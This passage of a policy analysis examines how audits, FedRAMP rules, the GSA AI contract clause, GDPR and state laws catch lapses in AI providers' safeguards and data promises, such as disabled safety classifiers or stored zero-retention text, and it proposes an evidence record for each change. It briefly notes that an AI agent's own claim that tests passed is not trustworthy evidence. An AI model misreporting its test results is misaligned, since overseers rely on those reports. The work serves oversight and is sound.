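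**A disabled classifier** fits the rules worst. If a provider deliberately switches off a classifier that prevents data leaks, it alters the service's risk profile, which is one of FedRAMP's tests for a transformative change. But a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons protects the public rather than the agency's data, so switching it off arguably doesn't affect the service's security or privacy.

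If the classifier stops by accident, nobody categorizes the change. FedRAMP calls an unplanned departure from the assessed state "drift". The failure could count as an incident, because that term includes violations of security policy. But an incident is reportable only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of agencies' data. When FedRAMP proposed this test, Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* described it as significantly narrower than the previous one. A provider's regular reports to agencies must list reported incidents or attest that none occurred. A provider whose weapons classifier had been off for months could probably truthfully attest to that.

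### What agencies can require by contract

Federal purchasing rules fill part of this gap. The White House budget office's Memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, tells agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. It also asks agencies to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

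The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for much of the government, has gone further by adopting a contract clause for large language models. After two drafts, GSA released the final text in late September 2026, which took effect on 19 October, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it use new terms before completing formal rulemaking. The law firm Bradley (2026) expects other agencies to use similar terms, since M-25-22 applies to all agencies.

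The clause covers government data that a model produces as well as data that users submit, so it removes the doubt about answers. It also takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting terms of service. Its main deadlines are:

| Event | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| It identifies a material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes answers worse | Tell the government within 7 calendar days |
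| It materially violates the clause | Tell the government within 72 hours |
| It plans to replace a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer both models side by side, for 30 days (major version) or 15 (minor version) |
| Another company is retiring the model | Pass on the notice within 5 business days |

The seven-day notice works much better for a disabled classifier than FedRAMP's rules do. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm the contractor found. But the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change. If the clause had covered the traffic that Anthropic's classifiers missed for eleven months, Anthropic could have met the deadline by reporting the gap in April 2026.

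The government may run automated tests on the system as its own users receive it, and may suspend use at any time (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). An agency could use this testing right to send planted strings or a harmless test phrase every day. Zava notes that such rights are of little use to a buyer without its own tests, and recommends trying them during a pilot. The clause also entitles agencies to a summary of recorded routing decisions and of which human reviewers had access, which could help them spot misrouted requests.

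Some duties are weaker than they first appear. The duty to provide a new model early requires only "reasonable efforts". If a contractor runs a lab's model on the contractor's own machines, the lab may have no duties under the clause, because GSA now extends them only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this limit during the consultation, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

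The June draft would have required contractors to give 30 days' notice before changing their data protection controls, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Neither Will nor Zava mentions that duty in the final version. If it was dropped, agencies might not have time to move sensitive work before a change. The draft also banned training on government data (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)), and Will doesn't list that ban among the terms GSA altered.

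### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 auditors test

Few private customers can negotiate terms like these. They usually rely on an auditor's report or certificate.

SOC 2 is a report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The provider describes its system and its main commitments to customers, and an accounting firm tests the controls that support them. Every report covers security, and the provider can add confidentiality, privacy, availability or accuracy of processing. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

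To test how a provider manages deployment changes, the auditor typically gets a list of the period's changes, picks a few dozen, and checks each for a review, a test and an approval. This is good evidence that engineers follow the procedure, but weak evidence that every change kept every promise to customers. If the provider made 5,000 changes in a year and the auditor picked 25, a particular faulty change had a 0.5% chance of being picked. Even if the auditor picked it, its paperwork might be in order. For example, the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning in 2026 had passed human reviews, automated reviews and several kinds of test.

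An auditor has a better chance of finding a control that stopped working. Suppose a provider promises to test its classifiers daily, and the test doesn't run for 21 days. An auditor who asks for the results from 25 random days in the year has about a 78% chance of picking at least one day in the gap. But if the provider never had a daily test, the auditor has no missing results to find.

The customer also has to wait for the audit report. If the audit period runs from October to September and the report follows in mid-November, a fault that lasts through October 2026 is covered by the November 2027 report, more than a year after the fault has ended. In between, the provider may offer a "bridge letter" stating that its controls haven't materially changed, but the customer has only the provider's word for this.

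Customers should also read the system description. The provider may have left out a new surface, and reports often exclude the controls of suppliers such as the server host. If the description doesn't mention ZDR, a clean report provides little evidence about it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Certifiers interview staff and sample documents to check that the company assesses its systems' risks and effects, assigns responsibility for them, audits itself and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A careful certifier might ask why a risk assessment omitted contractors' traffic. But a company with a sound exemption procedure can still flag the wrong account as exempt, and the certifier does not test whether a classifier ran on a given day.

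### Duties under general law

European data protection law gives business customers rights that don't depend on their bargaining power. An AI provider that handles personal data on a customer's behalf is a "processor" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 28 requires a contract that obliges the processor to give the customer the information needed to demonstrate compliance and to allow audits and inspections. A processor with general permission to use subcontractors must tell the customer before adding or replacing one that handles the data, so that the customer can object.

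A provider that sends prompts to a new logging company owes its European customers advance notice, but it may not owe notice for adding an internal log. The provider breaks the law if either log violates the customer's instructions, even if no outsider sees the text. If the provider decides to use the text for its own purposes, such as training, the law treats it as a controller, and it must justify that use itself. Fines for breaking a processor's duties can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The audit right is weaker in practice because large providers commonly offer their SOC 2 report first and restrict on-site inspections.

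The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024, its staff warned that companies selling access to AI models must keep their promises about customers' data, including promises not to train on it. In February, the staff warned that a company may break the law if it adopts looser data practices and discloses them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The staff warnings are not binding, and the commission's priorities change with its leadership, but the warnings rest on older cases, such as the FTC's 2004 charge that Gateway Learning applied a weaker privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one.

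The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone, so a published promise can be deceptive even if the company breaks it by accident. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos. That remedy goes further than most contracts do. Brown (2026) warns in *Customer data for AI use* that deleting a customer's documents doesn't remove what a shared model has already learned from them, so a standard deletion clause may come too late. However, the FTC usually can't impose a fine for a first offence of this kind.

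Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines such incidents mainly by actual harm, loss of control of a model or stolen model weights, so a missing classifier that nobody exploited would probably not qualify. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

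New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, July 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

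Those auditors will need to know exactly what a developer had promised on a given day. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had five versions between February and July 2026. The July version says that the "specifics may change" for its weapons safeguards and that updates will appear in Anthropic's risk reports. Those reports come out months apart, so a classifier could change long before the public learns of it. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in a separate framework, so breaking a promise in the policy does not automatically violate California law.

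### How much evidence should a provider owe?

One view is that a provider should accept liability for broken promises and submit to regular audits, but choose its own methods of keeping those promises. The provider knows its system best, so it can find the cheapest way to prevent a fault. Auditors can inspect secret code without publishing it, and engineers can fix a security flaw in minutes without first preparing evidence for thousands of customers. A hospital cares whether its records stayed private, and has little use for a description of the provider's release software.

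This works if the provider expects a breach to cost more than preventing it. If s is the cost of a check, d the chance that someone discovers a breach the check would have prevented, and P the resulting loss to the provider, liability gives it a reason to run the check only when

d × P > s.

Liability gives a provider the least incentive to check for faults that customers can't see. Suppose the check costs $1 million a year, and without it a breach is certain. If outsiders discover half of such breaches, the loss from a discovered breach must exceed $2 million for the check to pay for itself. For wrongly stored text, the discovery rate might be 5%, which raises the threshold to $20 million. Many contracts cap liability at about a year's fees, which for most customers is far less than that.

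Others think providers should produce evidence for each relevant change. Changes cause most of these faults, and an automated release system already has the test results, approvals and software versions, so saving them adds little cost or delay. A customer who sees that a test failed, or that nobody ran it, can stop sending sensitive data the same day. FedRAMP has moved partway towards this with notices that software can read, and it requires providers to share certification data through an online "trust centre" that other programs can query, according to Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*.

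The objections are serious but mostly concern who should see the evidence. An attacker could benefit from knowing that a classifier is down on one surface, and a rival could learn from a detailed description of a logging system. A provider can reduce both risks by giving an auditor the full record immediately, giving customers a shorter version, and withholding details of a weakness until it has been fixed. It is harder to deal with the fact that the provider produces its own evidence, because its engineers' test won't search a storage location they don't know about.

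Tetali prefers designs that require less trust. If the customer holds the stored text and the keys, or a device connects only to listed software, a careless engineer has fewer ways to break the promise. Such designs also protect against events that no audit could prevent, such as a court order to preserve logs. Customers also don't have to read thousands of notices, because their own software checks for them.

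These designs are expensive to build, and they can slow releases and make misuse harder to investigate. They also suit data promises better than safety promises, because attestation can't show whether a classifier recognises a new jailbreak. Someone also has to review each build, as Apple's system shows.

The case for such a design is strongest for text whose exposure nobody can undo, such as medical records or privileged legal documents. For safeguards, evidence for each change is more useful, because a missing classifier result is easy to count and dangerous to leave missing. Auditors' time is then better spent checking whether the evidence was produced honestly than collecting proof that someone clicked "approve".

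### A proposed evidence record for one change

The record below is a proposal. No regulator or standard requires it in this form. Take the example of an engineer who rewrites the code that saves API responses, including the override that stops the system from saving them for ZDR customers:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Hashes of the old and new code, settings and flags |
| Commitments at risk | ZDR; deletion of other customers' logs after 30 days |
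| Where it runs | The API in all regions, but not the chat app |
| Rule checked before release | A solver found no combination of settings that stores a ZDR response |
| Planted test | 500 strings from ZDR test accounts, none found; 500 from ordinary accounts, all found |
| Early rollout | 6,000 ZDR requests, no stored text found |
| If a part fails | Answer the request and store nothing; tested by disconnecting the settings service |
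| Later checks | Planted test daily; search for overdue text on day 31 |
| Known gaps | One supplier's error reports not searched |
| Approval | An engineer and someone responsible for customer contracts, with the time and their signatures |

If a change affects a classifier, the planted test would use a harmless phrase, and the rollout entry would compare the number of answers with the number of classifier results.

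FedRAMP already requires change notices to include some of this, such as the reason for the change, the plan for verifying it and the approver's name. The results of that verification and its known gaps would be more important additions. By the rule of three, finding no breaches in 6,000 requests is still compatible with a breach rate of 1 in 2,000, even if the search would have found every breach. Customers should see that figure instead of a statement that the rollout went well.

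Software should fill in the test results directly. FedRAMP defines "deterministic telemetry" as reproducible observations taken from the system itself, excluding anything a generative model has written. An AI agent could draft the description of a change, but its statement that the tests passed should not count as evidence.

The decision about which changes need a record should also be automated, because an engineer who thinks a new log contains only metadata will see no reason to file a record. The release system could require one for any change to a program that can write to persistent storage, choose a model's retention terms, or control whether a safeguard runs. If a provider makes 40 changes a day and 2% meet that test, it will produce about 290 records a year, few enough for a large customer's security team to read.

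Before a change reaches more than a small share of customers, the provider should add its record of the change to a log that it can't secretly rewrite. The provider then couldn't invent a test after an incident. In an emergency, engineers could release the change first and complete the record within a day.

An outside auditor could pick 60 of the 290 records and rerun their tests. If 15 of the records were false, the chance of missing all of them would be about 3%. The auditor should also compare the log with the software running in production, because a change with no record would never appear in the sample.
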